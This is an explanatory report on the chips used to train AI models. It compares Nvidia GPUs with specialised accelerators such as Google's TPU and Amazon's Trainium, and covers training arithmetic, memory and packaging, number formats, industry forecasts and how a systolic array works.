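# Specialised AI Chips, GPUs and 3D Stacking in the Training of AI Models

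## What a training chip does and what it is made of

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Companies use two kinds to train large AI models. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, began as chips for drawing video games, and Nvidia's GPUs have trained most of the large models so far. Specialised chips, also called custom ASICs or XPUs, do neural-network arithmetic and little else. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are the best known, and they provide a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Makers of both kinds are starting to stack pieces of silicon to fit more computing and memory into one chip. People in the industry disagree about whether specialised chips will displace GPUs in training, and much of the disagreement stems from what training requires of a chip.

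### Training is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Training adjusts these numbers by repeating three steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the network layer by layer, and the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change to each weight would have improved or worsened the predictions. The weight update then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves them.

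Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook from Google DeepMind, count the operations. Suppose N tokens reach a layer whose weights form a matrix of P rows and M columns. The forward pass multiplies the tokens' values by that matrix, which takes 2NPM operations: one multiplication and one addition for each weight, for each token. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size, one to find the corrections to the weights and one to carry the error back to the layer before. That adds 4NPM. Since P times M is the number of weights, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* arrives at a simple rule:

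training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

By this rule, training a model with 16 billion weights on a trillion tokens requires about 10²³ operations. One Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, would take about three years to do them at its full rated speed, and a thousand H100s would take a little over a day if they split the work perfectly.

The rule leaves out a few computations, most of them small. The weight update happens once per batch, however many tokens the batch holds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, found in *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks* that with large batches the update is a negligible share of the computation. Smaller steps between the matrix multiplications, such as rescaling a layer's values, take computation that grows with the width of the layer, while the computation for the multiplications grows with the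 square of the width, and the width is usually in the thousands. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, takes more computation than the operations the rule counts when a model with layers about 8,000 wide trains on passages longer than roughly 64,000 tokens, but it is itself mostly matrix multiplication.

Matrix multiplication also lets a chip do a lot of work on each number it fetches, because doubling the side length of two square matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold.

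### Three limits on a training machine

Three things limit the speed of training. The first is the number of operations a chip can do each second. The second is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can move data between its main memory and its arithmetic units. The third is the network that carries data between chips. A chip can usually calculate and move data at the same time, so a training step takes about as long as its slowest part.

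*How to Think About GPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives the example of adding two lists of about a billion numbers each, pair by pair, on an H100. The arithmetic takes only about 0.03 milliseconds. But each addition moves 12 bytes, four for each input and four for the result, and the H100's memory transfers 3.35 terabytes a second, so moving all the data takes about 3.8 milliseconds. The measured time was 4.1 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units were idle for about 99% of it.

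Matrix multiplication avoids this because it reuses the weights. In a common 16-bit format, each weight takes up two bytes and each token needs two operations per weight, so a batch of 300 tokens uses each byte of weights for about 300 operations. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the break-even batch at 298 tokens for the H100 and about 240 for most TPUs. Training batches are usually well above this, at thousands of tokens per chip. Batches are often smaller than the break-even size when running a finished model, because it generates its answer one token at a time, so memory bandwidth matters even more for running models than for training them.

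The network between chips is even slower than their memory. On Google's TPU v5p training chip, each link to a neighbouring chip carries about a twenty-fifth as much data per second as the chip's own memory, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*. Suppose two TPUs each multiply half of a large matrix and then swap partial sums. With the older TPU v5e's arithmetic speed and a link of 45 gigabytes a second, the arithmetic takes longer than the swap only if the dimension along which they split the matrix exceeds about 8,755. So designers build pods, groups of accelerators on a fast dedicated network that work as one machine. Google wires each TPU v5p directly to its six nearest neighbours, in pods of up to 8,960 chips. Nvidia uses switches that let every GPU in a group reach every other directly, and its Blackwell generation put 72 GPUs in such a group.

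### How a GPU differs from a specialised chip

A modern GPU is a large collection of small processors that can work independently. The H100 has 132 of them, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each contains four Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices, 128 general-purpose arithmetic units called CUDA cores, fast memory, and schedulers that switch between as many as 64 waiting programs. The CUDA cores are older than the Tensor Cores and did the geometry and colouring for video games. In AI work, they handle the steps between matrix multiplications.

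Google's TPU v5p has two large cores, while the H100 has 132 small ones. It has eight big matrix units where the H100 has 528 small ones, and four times as much fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits. Designers of specialised chips leave out the graphics circuits, most of the machinery for scheduling many unrelated programs at once, and the fast high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need and neural networks don't. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that control circuits took up just 2% of the silicon in the first TPU. With less control hardware, the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, has to plan much of what a GPU's hardware sorts out while it runs.

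Still, GPUs and specialised chips differ in degree. The H100's Tensor Cores do 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, against 66 trillion for its CUDA cores, so most of its arithmetic speed is already in matrix multiplication. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, is more specialised still. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that Rubin's built-in high-precision arithmetic is slower than that of the four-year-old H100 generation. Rubin remains more general than a TPU, though. Nvidia says a Rubin GPU has 224 streaming multiprocessors, a central scheduler, a video decoder and circuits that divide the GPU among several users' jobs. Specialised chips have also become more general, because a training chip has to keep working as researchers change their methods.

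### Inside the package

A training chip is usually a package of several dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. One or more of them are logic dies, which do the computing. Nvidia's H100 has one logic die, and its Rubin GPU has two, each as large as the chip-printing equipment allows. The logic dies for both Nvidia and Google are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, a foundry, meaning a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs its own GPUs. Google designs the TPU's architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns that into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI.

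Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, sit beside the logic dies. Each stack consists of dies of DRAM, the dense memory used in ordinary computers, with copper wires running down through them. The newest standard, HBM4, allows up to 16 DRAM dies in a stack less than a millimetre tall. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares an HBM4 stack, which has 2,048 data lines, with an ordinary memory module on a circuit board, which has 64. The stack moves data forty times as fast, almost entirely because it has more data lines.

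The logic dies and the memory stacks sit side by side on the interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, because a circuit board cannot carry so many fine wires. Under the interposer is the substrate, a coarser layer that connects the package to the board. The memory also has to sit right against the edge of the logic die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that designers can give only two of the die's four edges to HBM, because they need the other two for connections out of the package.

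Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. In 3D stacking, one die sits directly on another and the connections run vertically between them. HBM is a 3D stack of memory dies, and chipmakers are now extending the method to logic dies, connecting the layers with solder bumps or direct copper joints.

The leading training chips all use HBM, but some accelerators do not. Groq's LPU, a chip for running models, keeps its data in SRAM, a memory on the logic die that is faster than HBM but takes more space to store the same amount of data. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the SRAM's speed as 150 terabytes a second.

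### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move, so a chip can do more operations a second, but the results are less precise. Training is more sensitive to lost precision than running a model, because it adds up many tiny corrections that a low-precision format can round away. Even so, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that developers have been moving to lower-precision formats as new hardware supports them.

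A chip's quoted speed means little without the number format. Halving the bits from BF16 to FP8 doubles the speed of an H100 but more than quadruples that of a Rubin GPU. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 4 petaFLOP/s in BF16 (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second), 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in Nvidia's own 4-bit training format. Its speed in FP64 is 0.033 petaFLOP/s.

Analysts add up mixed fleets of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express each chip's computing capacity as a multiple of the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* measures the computing power of the largest AI developers this way. The table covers five chips, and its last two columns divide each chip's speed by the H100's. The specifications come from *How To Scale Your Model* and, for Rubin, from Nvidia.

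| Chip | BF16, petaFLOP/s | FP8, petaFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | H100e by BF16 | H100e by FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 17.5 | 19.2 to 22 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.92 | 1.8 (8-bit integers) | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

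A Rubin GPU is equivalent to four H100s or nearly nine, depending on the number format. The AI 2027 project's *Compute Forecast* uses both H100-equivalents and total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format. This measure makes formats easier to compare, but by my arithmetic it leaves the gap between the two Rubin figures unchanged.

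The unit also leaves out everything except arithmetic speed. The H200 counts as one H100 although its memory is over 40% faster. The two contain the same logic die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer HBM where the H100 has five, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. H100-equivalents also do not account for the network between chips, software quality or the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. Even a plain count of GPUs can mislead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, but he was counting dies, and each package holds two.

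### From the first TPU to Trainium

Google had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006 but had always concluded that its spare ordinary computers could do the work almost for free. According to Jouppi and colleagues, that changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would force it to double its data centres. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, and it went into service in 2015. The chip only ran finished models, using 8-bit integers, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. Jouppi and colleagues measured it running finished models 15 to 30 times as fast as the Nvidia K80, a GPU of the time that had no Tensor Cores.

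*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists the requirements that training adds to those of inference: more computation, more memory to hold intermediate results for the backward pass, numbers with a wider range than 8-bit integers offer, more freedom for researchers to experiment, and chips that work together on one job. Google began work on the second TPU in 2014 and deployed it in 2017. *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Google's own account, calls it the first specialised chip in production use for training.

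Amazon also made a chip for running models before one for training them. It released Inferentia in 2019 and announced Trainium, its first training chip, in December 2020. Customers could rent servers with Trainium from 2022.

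## Three views on which chips will train future models

People disagree about whether specialised chips will displace GPUs partly because they use "displace" in different senses. Specialised chips can displace GPUs in one sense but not in another.

### What "displace" can mean

In the loosest sense, specialised chips displace GPUs when their share of chips sold grows. This is already happening. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), forecasters expect servers built on custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. They expect custom chip shipments to grow by 44.6% over the year, against 16.1% for merchant GPUs (those sold to any buyer). If both rates held, custom chips would pass half of all shipments in about 2031. GPU sales can still grow while their share falls. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter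 that ended in October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier.

Sales are a poor guide to which chips train models, though, because these chips are mostly used for inference, the running of finished models. The consultancy Deloitte projected that inference would account for two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. On that projection, specialised chips could do half of all inference, and so a third of the world's AI compute, without being used for training.

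A stricter test is the share of all training compute, counting everyone who trains models, from frontier developers to universities and carmakers. This share is hard to measure because the same chip can train a model one week and run it the next.

The strictest test is whether most frontier training runs, the few that produce the most capable models of their time, use specialised chips. Only a few companies do these runs, so one company's choice of chip can change the share considerably. Specialised chips do best on this test. In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Nvidia's then chief executive that Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the world's top three models, had been trained on TPUs.

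Meta shows how the answer can depend on whether one counts chip shipments or frontier training runs. According to Tom's Hardware, it has installed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips to run models for Facebook and Instagram. These add to specialised chips' share of shipments, but Meta trains its frontier models on Nvidia GPUs and has ordered millions more Nvidia chips.

### The case that specialised chips will take over

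John Hennessy and David Patterson, computer architects who shared the Turing Award, argued for specialised chips in talks and essays in 2018 and 2019, before the boom in large AI models. For decades ordinary processors had become faster mainly because transistors shrank. Moore's law predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of silicon would double about every two years. Under a companion rule, Dennard scaling, each smaller transistor also used less power, so a denser chip ran no hotter. Dennard scaling slowed in about 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. By 2018 transistor density was about 15 times lower than Moore's law had predicted.

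Designers had two ways to make processors faster, and both were reaching their limits. One was to have the processor predict which instructions were coming and start on them early, but about 19% of the instructions an Intel Core i7 executed were wasted because of wrong predictions. The other was to add more cores. If 1% of a program has to run one step after another, 64 cores finish it less than 40 times as fast as one core but use 64 times the power. When Patterson spoke at an O'Reilly conference in 2018, microprocessors had improved by only 3% in a year.

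What remained was to design chips for one class of programs. Hennessy put it on a slide as "Only path left is Domain Specific Architectures". Such chips save energy in several ways:

- One instruction can drive many arithmetic units in lockstep.
- Software can plan the movement of data in advance. This matters because reading from even a small cache costs about 200 times as much energy as adding two integers.
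- The chip can use numbers with fewer bits.
- Programmers can write in languages built around matrix operations, which a compiler can map straight onto the hardware.

Patterson expected an outpouring of machine-learning chips that would improve even faster than Moore's law.

The outpouring of new designs came, but the argument supports TPUs less than it may seem to. Hennessy and Patterson counted GPUs as domain-specific chips too, alongside neural-network processors. Their reasoning explains why nobody trains large models on ordinary processors. Showing that TPUs beat GPUs would also require evidence that the parts a TPU leaves out still make GPUs much less efficient. In 2019 Hennessy and Patterson listed GPUs and TPUs among many competing designs and wrote that it was difficult to predict which would win, even though Hennessy chaired Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Patterson had worked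 on the TPU.

Google argues that the gains come from designing the whole system together. Amin Vahdat describes this approach in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's announcement of its 2026 chips. Engineers worked out how a trillion-parameter model splits across chips during training, and set the speed of the data centre network to match. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, took part in the design. Google also makes the CPUs that feed data to the TPUs, and Vahdat argues that this lets it save power across the system in ways that are impossible when different companies design the parts. For this generation, Google made separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i).

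Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September 2026 that Google offers 2.7 times better price-performance for training, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. He did not say which chip he was comparing against. He also claimed an 80% advantage for inference, which matches Vahdat's figure for TPU 8i against Google's previous TPU. The training figure is therefore probably also a comparison with an older TPU rather than an Nvidia GPU.

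Amazon's case is mostly about price. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, wrote in Amazon's April 2026 letter to shareholders that virtually all AI so far had run on Nvidia chips, "but a new shift has started". He compared it to the market for ordinary processors, where Intel once had nearly all the work and Amazon's own Graviton chip is now widely used. At scale, he expects Trainium to save Amazon "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The saving comes from not paying another company's markup, which Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, sum up with a line from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "your margin is my opportunity." Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, found that Trainium3 gives more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, a late version of Blackwell. That is the best independent evidence for Amazon so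 far, but the test measured running models, not training them.

Broadcom lays out chips for several companies besides Google, so it has the most to gain if many companies want their own. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects AI chip revenue to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double again to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. Tan also said that Broadcom had secured the supply to do it. Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026) lists the expected deployments through 2028: more than 10 gigawatts for Anthropic, over 5 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. (Companies measure big orders by the electric power the chips will draw.)

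Google and Amazon expect similar growth. Jassy says Amazon's chip business would bring in $50 billion a year if it sold chips as Nvidia does, and that it is growing by more than 100% a year, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). GeekWire reported in April that Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed and that customers had reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from broad availability. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028.

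These forecasts are strong evidence of displacement in chip sales but much weaker evidence of displacement in training. Anthropic plans to deploy gigawatts of the TPU v8i from Broadcom. Google designed that chip for inference, although Vahdat says both of the new chips can handle both training and inference. IEEE ComSoc describes OpenAI's first custom chips as inference chips too, and Jassy's claim about profit margins was about "relying on others' chips for inference".

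Suppose that by the end of 2028 Broadcom has delivered its gigawatts of chips, but its newer customers, OpenAI and Meta, still train their largest models on GPUs and use their own chips only to run them. That would be strong evidence against the view that specialised chips will take over training.

### The case that GPUs will keep training

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, made the company's case for years. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026, but Nvidia has kept to the same roadmap under interim chief executive Colette Kress, so his arguments are still the best statement of the company's position.

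Huang's main argument was that models change faster than chips do. He told Patel that matrix multiplication is an important part of AI but not all of it. A researcher may want a new form of attention, a hybrid with state-space layers (a different way of keeping track of long texts), or a model that borrows from diffusion, the method behind many image generators. A programmable chip can run any of these. A specialised chip takes several years to develop, and Huang warned journalists in Taipei that the model may have changed by the time the chip is ready, according to Mashdigi.

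Huang also thought that most progress comes from this kind of change. He estimated that Moore's law now gives a gain of about 25% a year, and that transistors improved by about 75% between Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Blackwell. But he claimed that energy efficiency rose 50-fold between the two generations. He attributed the difference to new algorithms and to spreading models across many connected GPUs, and said the gain would have been very hard to achieve without a programmable chip.

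Microsoft's experience supports Huang's point about the danger of designing chips too early. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft reportedly designed its first AI chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and the chip never ran production AI services at scale. Its successor came about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Tesla closed its Dojo training-chip project and uses Nvidia hardware for training.

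But Nvidia also has to commit to designs years ahead. Google's reply is to put chip designers and model builders in the same company, though Vahdat concedes that "hardware development cycles are much longer than software." And models do not always change as quickly as Huang implied. When Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, in December 2026, Xie and colleagues found no architectural innovation in it more recent than January 2025, and they approved of the caution. If frontier developers behave like this, a chip that takes three years to develop is less risky.

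Huang next pointed to Nvidia's pace. The company brings out a new generation every year, with Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. He challenged Patel to find another chip team that a customer could rely on in the same way. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* reports that Rubin Ultra doubles the number of GPU dies in a package from two to four, and that Feynman will stack its dies. Nvidia also seems to be delivering faster. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

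Huang's claim that only Nvidia can keep up a yearly pace now looks less certain. Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months through 2027. Amazon is slower, since Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025 and, under Jassy's timetable, Trainium4 will be broadly available in late 2027.

Nvidia's third advantage is that its chips are in every major cloud, so a startup that builds on them can move between clouds or install its own. Google and Microsoft both design AI chips, yet both already run Rubin in their clouds, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Huang said most of the Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud serve outside customers rather than Amazon itself. This advantage matters more for Nvidia's share of all training compute than for frontier runs, because a company that trains frontier models can commit to one supplier's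 chips for years.

The same goes, at least partly, for software. Nvidia has worked on CUDA, its programming platform, for about 20 years, and several hundred million GPUs can run it. Huang said that developers who build on CUDA can trust that a fault is probably in their own code. He also said that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI developer's software run twice as fast. Patel objected that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five companies with the money and staff to write their own low-level code, and that frontier developers already do so. Huang replied that nobody knows Nvidia's chips as well as Nvidia does.

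Patel then asked why, if all this was true, Anthropic was buying gigawatts of TPUs. Huang replied that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that without it there would be no growth in TPUs or Trainium. He said Anthropic had needed billions of dollars early on, and that Google and Amazon had invested and Anthropic had used their chips in return. Nvidia was not in a position to invest at the time, he said, and he called this his mistake. Nvidia has since invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

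I think the claim was already too strong in April, because Google trains its own models on TPUs, and it is harder to defend now that OpenAI and Meta have gigawatts of Broadcom chips on order. But Huang was right that demand is concentrated. Infobae reports that Amazon's chip business still depends largely on Anthropic and OpenAI, and Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027.

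Nvidia predicts that its revenue will grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and it has supply agreements to the end of the decade. The Next Platform expects Nvidia to dominate "for many years to come", and says in a heading that it "mostly owns training". People who are optimistic about Nvidia often concede that it may lose some of the inference market, as the venture investor Lior Prosor did when speaking to Observer.

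Nvidia's and Broadcom's forecasts can both come true. Broadcom's AI revenue would grow faster, so specialised chips would gain ground, but the $115 billion that Broadcom expects for all of fiscal 2027 is about what Nvidia took in during three months of 2026. These revenues exaggerate the gap in computing power, because Nvidia's include its full markup, whereas Google pays Broadcom for only part of the cost of a TPU. However, Broadcom's AI revenue overstates its accelerator sales, which make up only 73% of it, according to *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) in the Japanese business publication Toyo Keizai.

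The clearest evidence against Nvidia's view would be a frontier developer choosing to train its best model on TPUs or Trainium when it designs no chips and has taken no large investment from Google or Amazon. Until recently, such a developer had to rent the chips from those companies. Google has started to sell TPU systems for customers' own data centres, and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium from late 2027, so the next two years should be a fairer test than the last ten.

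### The case that the contest matters less than it seems

Some observers think it matters less and less which chips will train future models, because GPUs and specialised chips are becoming alike and because the same factories limit the supply of both.

The case for convergence is mostly inferred from what the companies are doing. Nvidia has gone beyond adding Tensor Cores to its GPUs. In November 2026 it introduced a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation, due in 2028, which suggests that it no longer expects one design to serve scientists and AI developers equally well. It has also added Groq's inference chips, the LPUs, to its range. According to The Next Platform's account of the roadmap, LPUs will use Nvidia's 4-bit number format in 2027 and share memory with its GPUs in 2028. Huang told Patel that Nvidia would integrate Groq into CUDA.

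Specialised chips are becoming more compatible with the software and hardware used with GPUs, and Google and Amazon are starting to sell their chips to other companies. TPUs now run PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, and Amazon has released a tool that lets PyTorch programs run on Trainium without rewriting. Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's fast network, so customers can combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one system (The Next Web, 2026).

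The product ranges now look alike too. Nvidia has Rubin and the LPU, Google has one TPU for training and another for inference, and Amazon has added Trainium3SR, an SRAM chip like the LPU, to its Trainium line. If this continues, by 2028 the main distinction may be between training chips and fast-inference chips, with every large maker selling both.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gives reasons to doubt that the chips are interchangeable. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he explains that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped its model to fit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and that the model runs poorly on TPUs. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, so it is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Patel also says that OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their weights at a time than Anthropic's do, which leads the two companies to favour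 different hardware. If developers keep fitting models to chips, it will become hard to change a model's design or its chip without changing the other. The convergence view would look wrong if, in 2028, moving a frontier model from a GPU to a TPU still meant redesigning the model or accepting a large loss of speed.

The argument about factories has more explicit supporters. Chiam, Xie and Wang report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta were all moving their main accelerators to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, in 2026. They expected AI to use nearly 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot add capacity quickly because it must first build cleanrooms, so a company that wants more wafers needs another customer to give some up. The three writers call TSMC the "kingmaker" and expect memory to be the next constraint.

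The chip sellers describe the same limit. Jassy told analysts that all makers of advanced chips use the same supplier, which has limited annual output and allocates a share to each. Amazon then has to decide how many chips to sell and how many to keep for its own cloud. Kress said on Nvidia's November call that demand was "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. By then Nvidia's supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes mainly to memory contracts.

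Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Tan of Broadcom said the company could ship "significantly more" chips, but that he had to ask whether customers would have data centres ready for them. A data centre that is not ready delays the use of GPUs and TPUs alike.

On this view, each TPU that Google orders largely takes the place of a GPU that Nvidia could have made, and vice versa. Competition between the two decides who owns the compute and who earns the profit, but has much less effect on how much compute there is. It still has some effect, because the chips differ in how much work they get out of a wafer. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the wafers for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs would make about 1.5 million TPU v7s. Which set of chips can train more depends on each chip's speed, its memory and how much of its rated speed it reaches in practice.

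Chiam and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for the next two years. Huang agreed that supply was short, but he told Patel that any bottleneck in chipmaking lasts two or three years at most once manufacturers see the demand. He was more worried about energy. The two forecasts are similar up to 2028 and differ mainly about what comes after.

Prices currently support the shortage argument. Kress said that customers renewing leases on Hopper chips, by then two generations old, were paying up to twice their original rate. A fall in rents, together with unsold accelerators from several makers, would count against the argument, as would a large supply of accelerators from outside TSMC that only one side could use. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's chips and joined Nvidia's data centre supply chain, and Intel's packaging is gaining ground with TPU and Trainium.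 But Chiam and colleagues still gave TSMC a clear technological lead.

### The points in dispute

The three views disagree on matters that evidence can mostly settle, and the rest of the report takes them in this order.

1. Do specialised chips still train models more efficiently? Google says that designing everything together saves power. Huang said that Nvidia gets the most work from each watt.
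2. Is training on them cheaper once everyone has taken a profit? Patel suggested that a custom chip need only be less than 70% worse than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's gross margin is about 70%. Huang answered that the companies that build custom chips have margins of about 65%, so customers save little.
3. How much do software and changing model designs protect GPUs, when the largest buyers can write their own code?
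4. Which chips have frontier developers really used for training, and is Anthropic an exception?
5. What does stacking dies gain, what limits it, and does it favour one kind of chip? Broadcom already ships stacked custom chips, and Nvidia plans to stack dies in Feynman.
6. How much compute can the factories supply, and for how long will they be the limit?
7. Who gets that compute, given that Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon are all trying to secure supply from the same few companies?

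## Whether specialised chips still train models more efficiently

Google and Nvidia each claim that their chips do the most computing per watt. Google's claim goes back to the first TPU, which multiplied matrices with a systolic array, a grid of simple arithmetic cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The chip read each input from memory once and used it many times, which saved energy.

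### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

Each cell does one multiply-and-add step at a time. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (Chowdhury, Silvestri and Vella, 2019) describes the procedure that the TPU follows. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. The inputs then enter from the left. On each tick of the chip's clock, a cell takes an input from the left and a running total from above, multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to the total. It then passes the input to the right and the new total down.

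An example two-by-two grid of cells holds the weights 2 and 3 in its left column and 4 and 5 in its right column, and its inputs are 10 and 100.

1. On the first tick, the top-left cell calculates 2 × 10 = 20. It passes the 20 down and the 10 to the right.
2. On the second tick, the 100 enters the bottom-left cell, which calculates 20 + 3 × 100 = 320. That is the first answer. The top-right cell meanwhile calculates 4 × 10 = 40 and passes it down.
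3. On the third tick, the 100 reaches the bottom-right cell, which calculates 40 + 5 × 100 = 540, the second answer.

The top-left cell is free after the first tick, so the next pair of inputs can follow immediately. For a grid N cells wide, a batch of B inputs takes 2N + B ticks, according to *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018). A 256 by 256 grid therefore needs 768 ticks for 256 inputs, running at a third of its full speed, and 4,608 ticks for 4,096 inputs, running at 89%. The array works best on long runs of inputs that share the same weights, which training batches supply. The first TPU also kept a second set of weights ready inside the array, so a new block could start right behind the previous one.

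The first TPU's array had 256 by 256 cells, so it did 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per tick. On each tick it read 256 inputs from the chip's memory and wrote 256 totals back, for a total of 512 memory accesses. If every cell had to fetch its weight, input and total from that memory and then write the new total back, the same work would take 262,144 accesses, 512 times as many. Ordinary processors need fewer accesses than this because they keep recent numbers in small memories near the arithmetic circuits, but they still fetch far more often than the array does.

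Fetching data takes so much energy because moving a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy to charge. An adder is tiny, while a large memory spreads over millimetres of silicon. Hennessy and Patterson's figure for reading a small cache is the energy of 200 additions. If 256 cells share one such read, each cell's share is less than the energy of one addition.

A bigger array can be slower. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, an array 256 cells wide processes a 600 by 600 matrix in nine blocks, which takes 18 microseconds. An array 512 cells wide needs only four blocks, but each takes four times as long, so the job takes 32 microseconds, with many of its cells doing nothing useful.

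### The first TPU's lead and how GPUs answered

Jouppi and colleagues found that the first TPU did 25 to 29 times as much inference per watt as Nvidia's K80 when they counted only the accelerators, and 14 to 16 times as much when they included the host computers. Speed varied widely across the six Google applications they tested. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 on one and no faster on another.

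The comparison was fair for Google's purposes in 2015, but it is weak evidence about training. The TPU used 8-bit integers and the K80 used floating-point numbers, which take more energy to multiply. One application also had to answer within 7 milliseconds, a deadline that training doesn't have. Under that limit the K80 reached 37% of its top speed, while the TPU reached 80%. Jouppi and colleagues noted that a newer Nvidia GPU, the P40, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's 92 trillion, but it came out too late for their test.

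The TPU reached only 23% of its peak speed on average, mostly because its array had to wait for weights to arrive from memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

Nvidia soon added matrix units to its own GPUs. Its 2017 V100 had 640 Tensor Cores, each of which did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick in a 16-bit format, for a total of 40,960 per tick. The TPU did 65,536 in 8-bit integers. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the Tensor Core as a systolic design too, but it works on blocks of only 4 by 4 numbers, and the weights move through it instead of staying in place. A Tensor Core therefore reuses each number it fetches less than a TPU's large array does, but it wastes less on small or awkwardly shaped matrices.

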